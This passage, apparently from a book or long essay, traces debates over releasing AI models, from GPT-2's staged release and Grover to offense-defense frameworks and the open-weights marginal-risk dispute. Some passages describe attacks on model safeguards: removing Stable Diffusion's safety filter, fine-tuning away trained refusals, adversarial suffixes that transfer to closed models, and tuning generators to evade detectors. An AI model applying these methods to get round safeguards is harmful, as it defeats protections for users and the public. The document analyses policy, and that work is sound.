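Zellers was not satisfied with the application process either. It took a lot of time, and the team had made up the rules without consulting anyone, so the next laboratory could easily choose different ones. Zellers wanted AI researchers and the people affected by their work to agree on shared norms that would encourage full reproducibility but discourage releasing an attack without an accompanying defence. For example, a researcher might first publish the code for a smaller model, and reviewers could then vote on whether to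 release the full weights. A dangerous model's release could still be delayed, but the laboratory that built it would no longer decide alone for how long.

### Salesforce and CTRL

Salesforce, a business software company, published a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in September 2019. According to its paper, *CTRL* (2019), the model had 1.63 billion parameters and was the largest language model publicly released up to that time. Users direct CTRL with control codes, which can be words such as "Reviews" or "Horror", or web addresses. When the team entered an invented CNN address with a 2007 date and a few words about a US president meeting a British prime minister, CTRL wrote a story about George W. Bush and Tony Blair. When they changed the year to 2018, it wrote about Donald Trump and Theresa May. Zellers had listed users' poor control over existing generators as one reason the generators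 were not very dangerous, and CTRL gave users more control.

Shevlane and Dafoe report that Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, had earlier criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. They also attribute to him Salesforce's announcement of CTRL, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*. The post acknowledges that people could use generated text to influence political decisions or harm individuals through false attribution. It compares CTRL to information security research, where researchers need access to tools to expose and guard against misuse.

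Socher had changed his mind about the danger but still favoured publication. This is consistent, because a harmless model can be worth releasing for its uses and a dangerous one to help defenders. But if both harmlessness and danger are reasons to publish, it is hard to see what finding about a model would have persuaded him to withhold it.

Experts at the Partnership on AI and members of Salesforce's own ethics council reviewed the plan to release CTRL, and the research team considered how people might misuse the model. The team published a code of conduct, which they acknowledged was not legally binding, and asked users to email them about how they were using CTRL. They preferred outside review and later monitoring to a self-imposed moratorium, which they thought history had shown to be inadequate. Monitoring can reveal uses nobody predicted, but people with bad intentions are unlikely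 to email the team.

The company also offered CTRL as a way to analyse generated text by estimating which part of the training data it most resembled. For a text *x* and a control code *c*, the calculation is

p(*c* | *x*) ∝ p(*x* | *c*) p(*c*)

The team gave every code the same starting probability, p(*c*), so the codes that made the text most probable ranked highest. The results were sensitive to small changes in the text. The closest match for "Global warming is a lie" was a Reddit forum for simple explanations, but adding a full stop changed it to a forum for unpopular opinions. The team warned that the method does not measure whether a statement is true. The ranking also does not show whether a person or a machine wrote the text, which a defender would usually want to know.

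### The premises behind prompt publication

These arguments rest on four premises, although their proponents did not all give them equal weight.

| Premise | Evidence that would test it | Equivalent in software |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can build the model anyway | The money and skill needed for a copy, and whether likely attackers have them | An attacker may find the same vulnerability independently |
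| Defenders need the real model | How well detectors work when their makers have the weights, a smaller model or only sample texts | A vendor needs the details of a vulnerability to write a patch |
| Secrecy fails | How soon someone leaks or reproduces a withheld model | A system should remain safe even if attackers know how it works |
| Warning people lets them protect themselves | Whether machine-written text deceives fewer people once they know about it | Users can install a patch or stop using the product |

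All four claims are partly factual, but researchers could most easily check those about copying and detection, and the Brown and Grover teams had begun to do so. The claims about secrecy and warnings relied more on experience with software. The usual objection to security through obscurity concerns an organisation that hides how its own system works. OpenAI was withholding a tool that people could use against others, so even temporary secrecy could help.

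A warning about machine-written news also differs from one about a software flaw, because readers have no patch to install and can only be more careful. OpenAI had already given that warning without releasing the full model. Howard answered that a tool most people cannot use stays "abstract and mysterious" to them, so they cannot make informed decisions about it.

If a disinformation campaign can spend $35,000 or $100,000 on a copy of the model, so can a large social network, which weakens the argument that defenders need a public release. The case for release is strongest when poorly funded defenders, such as academics and small charities, face well-funded attackers. But publishing the weights also helps poorly funded attackers, such as spammers who could not have trained GPT-2 themselves. Howard worried most about governments, while OpenAI expected its delay to work mainly against less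 capable groups. They could therefore agree on the price of a copy and still disagree about whether to release the model.

### OpenAI's reply to Zellers

Solaiman and colleagues responded to Zellers in the report that accompanied the full GPT-2. They agreed that releasing a generator had benefits for defence, but objected that "releasing models enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable". A propagandist who downloads Grover can use it immediately, while a defender who downloads the same file still has to build a detector.

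An attacker can also try to evade the detector by fine-tuning the generator on different text or changing how it selects words. A detector that catches more machine-written text may also flag more human writing, so websites have to worry about both kinds of mistake. Zellers and colleagues accepted much of this. They thought future generators that did not write from left to right might escape a detector based on Grover, and they wanted people to stay involved in moderation because software could wrongly flag real news.

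OpenAI also had evidence against the idea that a generator is its own best detector. Solaiman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that is not designed to generate text, and found that it detected GPT-2's writing more accurately than a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity did. Zellers and colleagues had found the reverse when they compared Grover with BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa. Both groups trained their detectors on examples of generated text. A defender may therefore need only a large enough set of samples, which OpenAI could publish without the weights.

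Access to a model's weights lets defenders run experiments that fixed samples do not allow. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing, as an attacker might, and found that this made the output much harder for Grover to detect. They could do this without a public release only because OpenAI had chosen them as partners.

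## Shevlane and Dafoe's framework and their case for more caution

OpenAI and the teams that published rival models had all defended their decisions by comparing AI research with computer security. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, researchers affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought the comparison had misled both sides. Their paper, "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge", begins with GPT-2 and the security arguments about it. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but this depends on facts about software, such as how easily a vendor can fix it. They thought AI researchers had adopted the conclusion without checking whether similar facts held in their own field.

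Shevlane and Dafoe broke the question of whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders into smaller ones. Peter Swire, and later Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel, had already analysed when secrecy helps defenders in security and counterterrorism. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about scientific knowledge in general, so researchers can ask their questions about a virus or a door lock as well as a language model.

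### What attackers gain

Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or by learning it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. A gang already exploiting a web browser flaw gains nothing from a researcher's report about it, and may lose its advantage once the vendor responds.

Publishing a discovery may help attackers even if one of them has already made it, because others may not know about it. A government that finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret, since other people's use of it would alert the vendor. Spammers who sell tools to each other, by contrast, may spread a new method quickly.

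Attackers also have to be able to absorb the knowledge and apply it. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, described what this involves, using voice-cloning software as an example. An attacker needs someone with the right skills, enough published information to reproduce the software, and a way around any safeguards. The software is more useful if it fits into something the attacker already does. A gang that runs phone scams, for example, can add a cloned voice without changing much else. It is also more useful where callers can easily fake their number, as they could in the United States, because a cloned voice can then seem to come from a relative's phone.

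Ovadya and Whittlestone also pointed out that capable attackers may never notice a technique, or may abandon it if it does not seem worthwhile. Face2Face, which changes a person's facial expressions in video in real time, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. They thought this made harmful use much less likely. But they warned against treating a past lack of misuse as evidence that a technique is harmless, because a single convenient program might be enough to bring it into wide use. They called this process an "access ratchet" because people who have gained access to a technology generally cannot be made to give it up.

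### What defenders gain

The same two factors apply to defenders. A vendor that has already received a private report learns little from the public version, and a social network that can train its own GPT-2 does not need OpenAI's. Defenders also differ in how much they can do with what they learn. A bank's security team can act on a technical paper that most of the bank's customers would not understand.

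Shevlane and Dafoe added three factors for defenders: how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how much it costs to spread that solution to everyone who needs it.

A weakness in any of these three can cancel out strength in the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a software flaw gives a 90% chance that someone finds a repair, and that the repair would reach 80% of the people at risk. Publication would then protect 72% of them on average. For a different problem, the chance of finding a solution might be 30% and its reach 20%, so publication would protect only 6%. If many more researchers joined in and raised the chance of finding a solution to 60%, that figure would still be only 12%. The number of people who can work on a published problem, which advocates of openness usually emphasise, therefore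 matters much less when the solution is hard to distribute.

### The "Goldilocks zone"

Shevlane and Dafoe combined the two factors for attackers into what they called a "Goldilocks zone". Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are capable enough to use a result but could not have discovered it themselves.

This can be written with two thresholds. Let *u* be the capability someone needs to use a publication, and *d* the capability needed to make the discovery independently. An attacker with capability *c* is in the zone if

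*u* ≤ *c* < *d*

The position of the zone depends on what the researcher publishes. If the researcher publishes only an idea, a user still has to write the code, collect the data and train a model, so *u* is high and the zone contains only fairly capable people. Publishing the code lowers *u*, although the user still needs data and computing power. Publishing the weights lowers it much further, because the user only has to run the trained model. The zone then extends to people with little skill or money, who probably far outnumber those who could train a model themselves.

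This fits OpenAI's expectation that its delay would work mainly against less capable groups. A government that could train a model like GPT-2 would gain little from the published weights, while they would help a spammer who could install a program but could not spend $50,000 on computing.

The upper threshold can fall even if the laboratory publishes nothing more. It fell when other researchers released code that Gokaslan and Cohen could adapt. As code becomes available and computing becomes cheaper, more attackers can train their own model instead of depending on someone else's weights, so each further month of delay keeps the model from fewer people.

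Publishing GPT-2's weights also helps defenders who could use the model but couldn't train it themselves. A university laboratory, for example, might be able to run experiments on the weights but not afford the training. A spammer in the same position benefits for the same reason, so deciding whether to publish requires more than counting the attackers it would help.

Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguished three hazards that partly match these stages. Ready-to-use software is a product hazard, which mainly helps people with little technical skill or little motivation. Code, trained models and detailed instructions are data hazards, which help people who have some skill but no access to top researchers. Research creates an attention hazard when it makes someone realise that a technology could serve their purposes. Attention hazards don't fit neatly into the Goldilocks zone, because they can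 affect people who could have made the discovery themselves but hadn't thought to try.

Reducing one hazard can make another worse. Researchers could avoid giving criminals ideas by saying little to journalists about voice cloning. But Ovadya and Whittlestone thought telephone companies might not make it harder to fake a caller's number without some public concern.

### A software flaw compared with GPT-2's weights

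The table applies each factor to a typical flaw in a widely used program and to the weights of the largest GPT-2. "Authors" marks points that Shevlane and Dafoe made about software or about AI misuse in general. "Inference" marks points inferred by applying their factors to the flaw or to GPT-2.

| Factor | Typical software flaw | GPT-2's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers: counterfactual possession | Authors: attackers may find the flaw independently. Inference: some share or sell what they find | Inference: well-funded groups could train an equivalent; most spammers would have to wait for someone to publish one |
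| Attackers: capacity to absorb and apply | Inference: using a description of the flaw takes skill, but using a finished exploit may take very little | Inference: running the model takes modest skill; running a convincing campaign takes more work |
| Defenders: counterfactual possession | Inference: the vendor may not know about the flaw until someone reports it | Inference: large companies could train an equivalent; most academics and charities could not |
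| Defenders: capacity to absorb and apply | Inference: the vendor has the code and engineers who understand it | Inference: researchers can study the model; most readers cannot do anything with it |
| Defenders: additional people working on a solution | Inference: publication brings in other researchers and puts pressure on the vendor | Inference: publication lets more researchers work on detection and misuse |
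| Defenders: an effective solution exists | Authors: a patch can usually remove the flaw | Authors: detection has limits, and changes in behaviour may only reduce the harm |
| Defenders: cost of spreading the solution | Authors: the vendor can distribute a patch fairly cheaply. Inference: some users install it late or never | Authors: changing social practices is difficult and expensive. Inference: many websites and readers would have to act separately |

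The two columns differ most in the last two rows, which reflect the EFF's objection that GPT-2 had no vendor to repair the problem. The rows on attackers are less clear. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's later doctoral thesis, which drew on 42 interviews, says that many research groups could have reproduced GPT-2 because they could afford to train it. That is little evidence about whether spammers and harassers could have done the same.

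The software column describes the situation around 2020 and may already be out of date. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier quotes Melissa Hathaway's argument that AI models can now find exploitable flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. If attackers can use such models, they are more likely to discover a flaw independently, and vendors may receive more reports than they can handle.

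### Pathogens, locks and nuclear weapons

Shevlane and Dafoe compared software with several fields in which defenders cannot respond as easily. Publishing a way to make a virus more dangerous may prompt others to develop a vaccine. But that can take years, and health services then have to give the vaccine to many people, while an attacker needs to produce the virus only once. Dario Amodei, who signed the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, has written that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology". According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a forum post that quotes him, he also thought future technology might shift the balance towards defense.

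They also discussed master-key systems, common in offices and university buildings, in which each door has its own key and a master key opens them all. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way for someone with an ordinary key to one door to work out the master key by cutting a few test keys. The flaw resembled a software vulnerability in being specific and easy for anyone to describe and check. But lock makers could not fix it by sending out an update, and building owners would have had to pay to replace or alter their locks.

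Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because knowing how to design a nuclear weapon does little to help a city withstand one. Under the framework, the risk also depends on whether attackers can use what is published. Few groups can obtain the material and industrial equipment to build a nuclear weapon, so most people who read a design could not use it. Restricting materials can therefore prevent harm even after some knowledge becomes public. GPT-2's weights had no comparable restriction, since a user could run them on an ordinary computer or with some rented computing time.

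These examples give reason to question the claim that openness generally makes people safer, but they do not show which of them AI most resembles. Shevlane and Dafoe considered several kinds of AI misuse, including facial recognition that targets vulnerable groups, video that impersonates people, and drones that disrupt air traffic. The defences differ greatly. An airport might invest in equipment to stop drones, for example, while a persecuted minority may have no practical defence against a government's facial recognition.

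### Why social practices are hard to patch

Shevlane and Dafoe argued for more caution in AI mainly because much of its misuse exploits the way people behave. One of their examples was a fraud in which criminals used a faked voice to impersonate a chief executive. The vulnerability is people's habit of trusting a voice they recognise on the telephone.

A company could require staff to call back on a known number before transferring money, or require a second person to approve large payments. These rules might work well, but they would slow down ordinary payments, and a criminal could still pressure an employee into skipping a step. Each business would also have to adopt them separately, and a faked voice would remain just as useful against anyone who had not.

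Repairs to software can be much faster. The Morris worm, a program that disabled about 6,000 computers, was halted by software patches the day after its detection, according to *Distillation of The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a reader's summary from 2022. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI vulnerabilities to be "on average harder to patch than software vulnerabilities", although they thought technical, institutional or behavioural solutions could counter many forms of misuse.

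Their conclusion is less convincing where a few organisations can protect many people. Email providers, for example, filter out much of the spam that people would otherwise have to recognise themselves. Telephone companies might similarly reduce fraud by making it harder to fake a caller's number. Both measures give criminals fewer chances to exploit people's tendency to trust what they read or hear, although neither corrects that tendency. How hard a social vulnerability is to patch therefore depends partly on whether attackers have to go through a service that someone controls.

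Shevlane and Dafoe had two doubts about detection software, which seems the most obvious way for AI research to provide its own defence. They worried, as OpenAI did, that publishing a detector also helps attackers evade it. They also thought that even an accurate detector may be too expensive or intrusive to use. For example, a telephone company that wanted to find every faked voice would have to analyse its customers' conversations.

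Later work on faked images and video, or "deepfakes", raised the same difficulty. Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, wrote that journalists and civil society groups wanted access to detectors, but that wide access would also give adversaries information that could make the detectors less effective. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021) similarly predicted that sharing robust detectors around the world would become harder as synthetic media became more sophisticated and common. By contrast, almost everyone can install a software patch without making it less effective for others, although attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs.

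### The excuse that someone else will publish

Shevlane and Dafoe asked researchers assessing whether publication would help attackers to count the chance that attackers would discover the knowledge outside the scientific community, but not the chance that another scientist would publish it. This excludes the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that withholding a result is pointless because another team will soon publish it.

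Suppose three laboratories are each about to release a similar text generator. Each expects the other two to go ahead, so each concludes that its own release will do no additional harm. All three publish, and spammers get a tool they would not have had if the laboratories had all waited. Each laboratory predicted correctly, but only because the others reasoned the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to know what the research community as a whole should do, and the community cannot justify publishing on the grounds that its own members will publish anyway.

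A laboratory that acts alone may reasonably find this rule too demanding. If the other two publish regardless, it loses the credit and prevents very little harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this the defector problem, because groups that ignore an agreement can gain an advantage over those that keep it. The rule gives a poor estimate of what any one laboratory's delay will achieve, and it works best as a reason for laboratories to coordinate.

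Coordination would be difficult in a field as fragmented as AI. In his thesis, Shevlane counted nearly 500 organisations behind the more than 1,000 papers at one major conference in 2020. Universities, which normally contribute more than half the papers, have less power than companies to stop their researchers from publishing. He concluded that the field's structure was poorly suited to delaying releases.

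Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI considered what other laboratories would do. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post on a related model that listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting possible applications. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that he and his colleagues had read the post and expected Google to release its work in the usual way. They took this as a reason to speak first and influence how people discussed text generators. OpenAI could instead have used the same prediction as an excuse to release GPT-2 in full.

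A laboratory can still consider what others have already published, because attackers already have access to it. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, reported that AI21 Labs released a 345-million-parameter text generator on the grounds that the public versions of Grover and GPT-2 were the same size. Unlike the excuse, which relies on a prediction, this reasoning relied on existing models. Researchers later disagreed at length about which existing tools to use as the baseline for a new release.

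Shevlane and Dafoe also recommended judging whole strands of research instead of single papers. Most papers improve only slightly on earlier work, so an author can nearly always say that publishing theirs will make no difference. After the GPT-2 announcement, a researcher mocked OpenAI on Twitter by noting that the model had beaten the previous record by just 0.8 on a standard measure of word prediction. But many small improvements can together turn a clumsy text generator into a convincing one. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this the slow drip problem. They also described a composition problem, in which someone combines two harmless results into something dangerous.

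Acting on the risks of a whole strand of research is difficult because nobody is in charge of it. Shevlane later wrote that staged release requires a laboratory to identify a capability that is both risky and not yet widely available. GPT-2 was an unusually good candidate because it wrote noticeably better than earlier models. But this requirement drew attention away from some of its other possible uses, such as sorting through private messages for surveillance, at which GPT-2 was at best slightly better than models that were already public. Assessing the whole strand would bring such risks back into view, but it would not show a particular team when to stop.

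### What the framework leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe considered only how publication affects security. Research can also advance science, improve products and help people in ways unrelated to security. Those benefits might justify publishing a result that helps attackers more than defenders, and there might be other reasons to delay one that slightly favours defenders.

They also presented their conclusion about AI as tentative. They did not measure how many attackers were in the Goldilocks zone, how much defenders learned from a release, or how often society adapted in time. Their examples and general reasoning are enough to show that AI researchers cannot simply assume that publication favours defence, but not that GPT-2 in particular would have helped attackers more than defenders. Someone could accept every factor in their framework and still think OpenAI should have released the full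 model in February, because they thought GPT-2 was of little use for deception or that researchers would have learned a lot from it.

The framework also has no common unit for its factors, so a reader cannot add the number of new researchers to the cost of a solution and compare the total with the number of spammers who gain a tool. Two people might fill in the table the same way but weigh its rows differently. The framework is most useful for finding out which factual question people disagree about.

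*[Link and commentary] The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a 2020 forum post, praised Shevlane and Dafoe's paper as readable and full of useful ideas but pointed out that it never explicitly mentioned global catastrophes or human extinction. The writer guessed that they had kept to familiar examples so that a wider audience would take the paper seriously. He or she would have preferred some mention of the larger risks, but thought leaving them out was probably sensible.

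In the comments, one reader worried that frameworks for analysing risk might lead people to tick boxes and avoid responsibility instead of thinking about a new threat. The writer replied that this framework mostly helps people organise their thoughts, and that even a crude checklist could help researchers who would otherwise hardly think about the risks. Both points seem fair. The factors give a researcher good questions to ask, but a laboratory that wants to publish could easily answer each in its own favour, especially when nobody has measured anything.

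### Which fields AI should learn from

Shevlane and Dafoe wanted AI researchers to draw on many neighbouring fields and then develop policies for their own problems. Ovadya and Whittlestone had begun looking at biosafety, information security and the review boards that oversee research on people in July 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its two largest GPT-2 models.

Biosafety rules sort microorganisms into groups by risk and require stricter precautions for the more dangerous ones. A researcher can handle the safest on an open bench, but work on Ebola requires special clothing, an airlock and separate waste disposal. Outside bodies set the levels, a safety officer enforces the rules inside the laboratory, and local authorities may audit it without warning. A similar system for AI could set different release conditions for different models. Someone would first have to decide what makes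 one text generator more dangerous than another, which is difficult if the danger depends on who uses it.

Review boards assess each proposed study separately. They exempt studies with minimal risk, give slightly riskier ones a quick review and examine the rest in full. They can also suspend a study after approving it, which would help with research whose risks become clearer over time.

Ovadya and Whittlestone still drew on computer security as a model. Their list of practices worth adapting included coordinated disclosure and organisations that manage it, along with safety levels, training and outside experts who assess each case. They cautioned that they had not checked how widely other fields followed these practices or whether the practices did more good than harm. They also noted that secrecy, which security researchers often distrust, was reportedly crucial for spam filters.

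Shevlane and Dafoe set out the choices a laboratory has besides publishing everything or nothing. It can release a paper, some of the data, the code, a weaker model or a complete system. It can publish immediately, on a fixed date, after a regular review, or in response to an outside event, such as another team copying the work. It can give access to everyone, to people who apply, or to those who have passed an audit. OpenAI's six-month review and the Grover team's application process were both among these options.

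Ovadya and Whittlestone thought people disagreed about these choices for several reasons. Some value openness for its own sake, while others worry that restrictions will concentrate power in a few laboratories or cause needless alarm. People also disagree about whether delay works and whether AI will become dangerous enough to justify building new procedures early. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework mainly helps assess whether delay works. It cannot be used to decide how much security to give up for a more open field.

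Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, pointed researchers to the release norms of nuclear science, the life sciences and cryptography, but did not work through what each would mean for AI. Cryptography is a strong example of openness because its researchers normally publish encryption methods so that others can look for weaknesses before people rely on them. Nuclear science is an equally strong example of secrecy, so a laboratory could easily pick whichever field supports what it already wants to do.

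Her list of ten considerations was broader than Shevlane and Dafoe's. Like them, she asked what resources an attacker would need and whether anyone could limit or reverse the harm. She also asked who would suffer it, how long it would last, and whether the victims would find out and be able to seek compensation. Someone who receives a fake message may never learn that a machine wrote it, let alone which laboratory built the model. She included accidents and gradual social changes as well as deliberate misuse, and counted the benefits society loses when researchers do not publish.

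Crootof recognised that a company might use safety as an excuse for secrecy, a concern also raised in the 2018 report on malicious use. She argued that a laboratory withholding a system can still explain what the system does and why it has not been released, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. This would expose a flimsy excuse, but outsiders may struggle to check a more plausible one without access to the model.

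She was also wary of relying too heavily on the argument that a laboratory cannot undo a release. Nobody can predict every misuse, so applying this argument strictly would justify withholding almost anything. She wanted researchers to agree on principles before the next difficult case, but left open whether researchers, their institution, an independent board or a government should apply them. She thought different bodies might need to assess different kinds of harm.

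## The marginal-risk position and the dispute over open model weights

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about scientific publication in general, but within a few years people in AI were arguing mostly about publishing trained models' weights. OpenAI had finished GPT-2's staged release by putting the largest model's weights online, but it did not release the weights of GPT-3, a much more capable model that followed in 2020.

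### Access without publication

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to a model on OpenAI's servers and get the output back. The customer never holds the weights. In a comment to the US government four years later, OpenAI (2024) repeated its original reasons for this choice, which were that sales helped pay for its research and safety work, and that it could respond to misuse more easily because it could still change who had access.

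In 2022 Shevlane called this kind of arrangement "structured access". The developer lets people use a model but controls how they use it, for example by limiting the number of requests, keeping records and cutting off anyone who breaks the rules. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) placed API access near the middle of a scale from fully closed to fully open models. Solaiman, who was first author on OpenAI's GPT-2 report, thought an API allowed some outside research while the developer kept track of it. The drawback was that a few large companies decided who could study their models and how.

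In 2019, EFF worried that OpenAI's example would lead other laboratories to publish less. Solaiman later plotted language models by date and method of release, and found that closed and limited releases became more common after GPT-2. This fits EFF's concern but does not show that GPT-2 caused the change. The larger models mostly came from big companies, which may have had commercial reasons to keep them private.

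The meaning of "staged release" changed along with the practice. In 2019 it meant publishing a family of models, smallest first, each of which anyone could download. In 2022 Stability AI staged the release of a single model, the image generator Stable Diffusion. It first let people use the model on a server and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. The term became even vaguer once companies were offering their best models only through APIs. According to *Staged release*, a forum post, it could then mean offering a weaker version first, admitting a small number of users, or leaving out features such as fine-tuning.

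The post's writer doubted that such stages mattered much while each new model was only slightly better than the last, but expected them to matter more once a small advance could make a catastrophe possible. The two meanings of staged release also differ in whether a company can reverse a stage. OpenAI could not take back any stage of GPT-2's release, whereas a company that widens access to an API can narrow it again. An API release also need not end in publication, while an embargo on a software flaw normally does. GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about staged release in the newer sense.

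### The case against opening the most capable models

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) applied Shevlane and Dafoe's framework to the downloadable weights of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. They accepted that openness in AI had so far done more good than harm, but they worried about future models that might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They thought some of these models would be too dangerous to open, at least at first. They tentatively concluded that opening AI models helps attackers more, relative to defenders, than opening software does.

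They argue, in part, that attackers can change the models they download. Users could remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. They can also fine-tune a model to restore abilities that its developer had trained it not to use. An open model can also make closed ones less safe. Researchers used two open models to find character strings that, when added to a harmful request, made the models comply. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights were private.

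Seger and colleagues also estimated how much money an open release saves an attacker. They put the cost of training the largest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, at between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, and the cost of running it at about $4 an hour, so $100 would pay for a day's use. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, anyone who can afford $100 but not $1.7 million is in the Goldilocks zone, at least financially.

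Defenders have more trouble repairing a model than a program. Researchers often cannot tell which part of a model causes a fault, and their fixes tend to be partial. Even a good fix may not reach the people most likely to misuse the model. A software patch protects whoever installs it, though many people are slow to do so. A safety update to a model usually stops its user from doing something, so users who want the old behaviour, including criminals, have a reason to keep the old version.

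This last point adds to Shevlane and Dafoe's account, in which the main difficulty was changing how society works. Some of the other points concern flaws in a model, such as bias and susceptibility to malicious instructions, a different problem from the one GPT-2 raised.

Seger and colleagues proposed several alternatives to opening a model, including staged release, research access through an API, downloads for approved auditors, and rewards for people who report safety problems. Approved downloads had already proved vulnerable to leaks in early 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and the weights leaked within about a week. Alternatives that keep the weights on the developer's servers avoid this kind of leak, but the weights could still be stolen. Seger and colleagues also expected that some models could be opened later, once society was better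 prepared, which resembles an embargo with no deadline.

### Asking for evidence of marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, thought critics of open weights had skipped a step. A language model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus, but so may a search engine. To show that opening a model makes people less safe, a researcher has to show that it adds to the danger that already exists. They called this addition the marginal risk:

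marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk without it

Their co-authors included many academics as well as people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, organisations that had released open models. Like the Grover team, they borrowed from threat modelling in computer security. They divided an assessment into six steps and applied them to two cases.

| Step | Searching automatically for software vulnerabilities | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
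|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups, targeting acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already use automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Several layers of protection; defenders search for flaws too; companies reward people who report them | Websites can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
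| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with open models | Users can fine-tune open models on a particular person; there are real victims |
| 5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop; action against specialised models and the images is more practical |
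| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep access to the best tools, and better models will not greatly change the balance | People will go on misusing existing models even if later ones are safer |
| Conclusion in early 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

For the first case, Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 some code that contained a recently discovered flaw. Both identified it, so here the open model gave an attacker no more help than the closed one. One example is weak evidence, and their conclusion assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. By 2026 companies were restricting models because they could find and exploit software flaws, so the low risk rating should not be applied to current models. Kapoor and colleagues had expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved.

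They then graded seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four of the six gave no evidence of marginal risk, and two gave some. The only study to complete every step concerned computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. It measured how common such images already were, traced most of them to Stable Diffusion, and explained why the usual defences worked poorly against open models.

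Kapoor and colleagues graded Seger and colleagues' paper on its discussion of malicious software and found it incomplete. The paper did not describe how common malware attacks already were, or compare open models with closed ones or with information on the internet. Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 paper on synthetic media did better, addressing every step at least partly, but it made few direct comparisons with closed models or other technologies.

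Musser's study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. But a propagandist also has to maintain convincing accounts and avoid being caught by social networks, and Kapoor and colleagues thought this probably cost far more than the writing. If so, a free text generator saves a propagandist only a small part of the total cost. This criticism applies equally to the fears about GPT-2.

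The grades do not show that open models are safe. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, but that it could not by itself show that open models increased the danger. They also chose the seven studies themselves and did not require that the studies compare open models with anything. Seger and colleagues were writing largely about models that did not exist yet, so they could not have cited attacks that used those models.

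The two groups disagree most about what to do before anyone has good evidence. Kapoor and colleagues wanted governments to fund research and to consider further measures if it showed a significant marginal risk. They were wary of rules that developers of open models could not follow, such as being held responsible for everything users did later. Seger and colleagues wanted a rigorous risk assessment before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Waiting for evidence of real attacks has a drawback, since that evidence can arrive only after the weights are out. But, as Crootof objected, fear of harms that nobody can predict could justify withholding almost anything.

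Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their six steps could not settle whether to release a model. The steps do not include comparing risks with benefits or estimating what society loses when a model stays closed, and they cover only the kinds of misuse that somebody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues listed research among the benefits of open weights, including work that used the smallest version of GPT-2 to explain how parts inside a language model produce its behaviour. Researchers could not have done this work through an API that returned only text.

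### The NTIA inquiry and OpenAI's account of GPT-2

In October 2023 a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked for public comments and published the report in July 2024. The report assessed open models by the risks and benefits they added beyond those of closed models and existing technology. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open models and recommended that the government monitor the risks, but it did not rule out restrictions later. The report's approach was close to what Kapoor and colleagues had proposed.

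OpenAI opened its comment to the NTIA with GPT-2. The company now said that the model had seemed useful but might also have helped people write phishing emails, so OpenAI had experimented with a staged release. When it saw no significant misuse, it became confident enough to publish the full weights.

This account leaves out that OpenAI had announced no stages in February 2019, and that other laboratories had published models of similar size by November. The lack of observed misuse may mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never much use to criminals. Kapoor and colleagues mentioned the same finding in their history of open models but drew no conclusion about whether the delay had worked.

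OpenAI went on to defend its later use of APIs. It said that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own computers. This is an advantage of controlled access, but the hackers may have moved to an open model afterwards, so it is unclear how much the disruption set them back.

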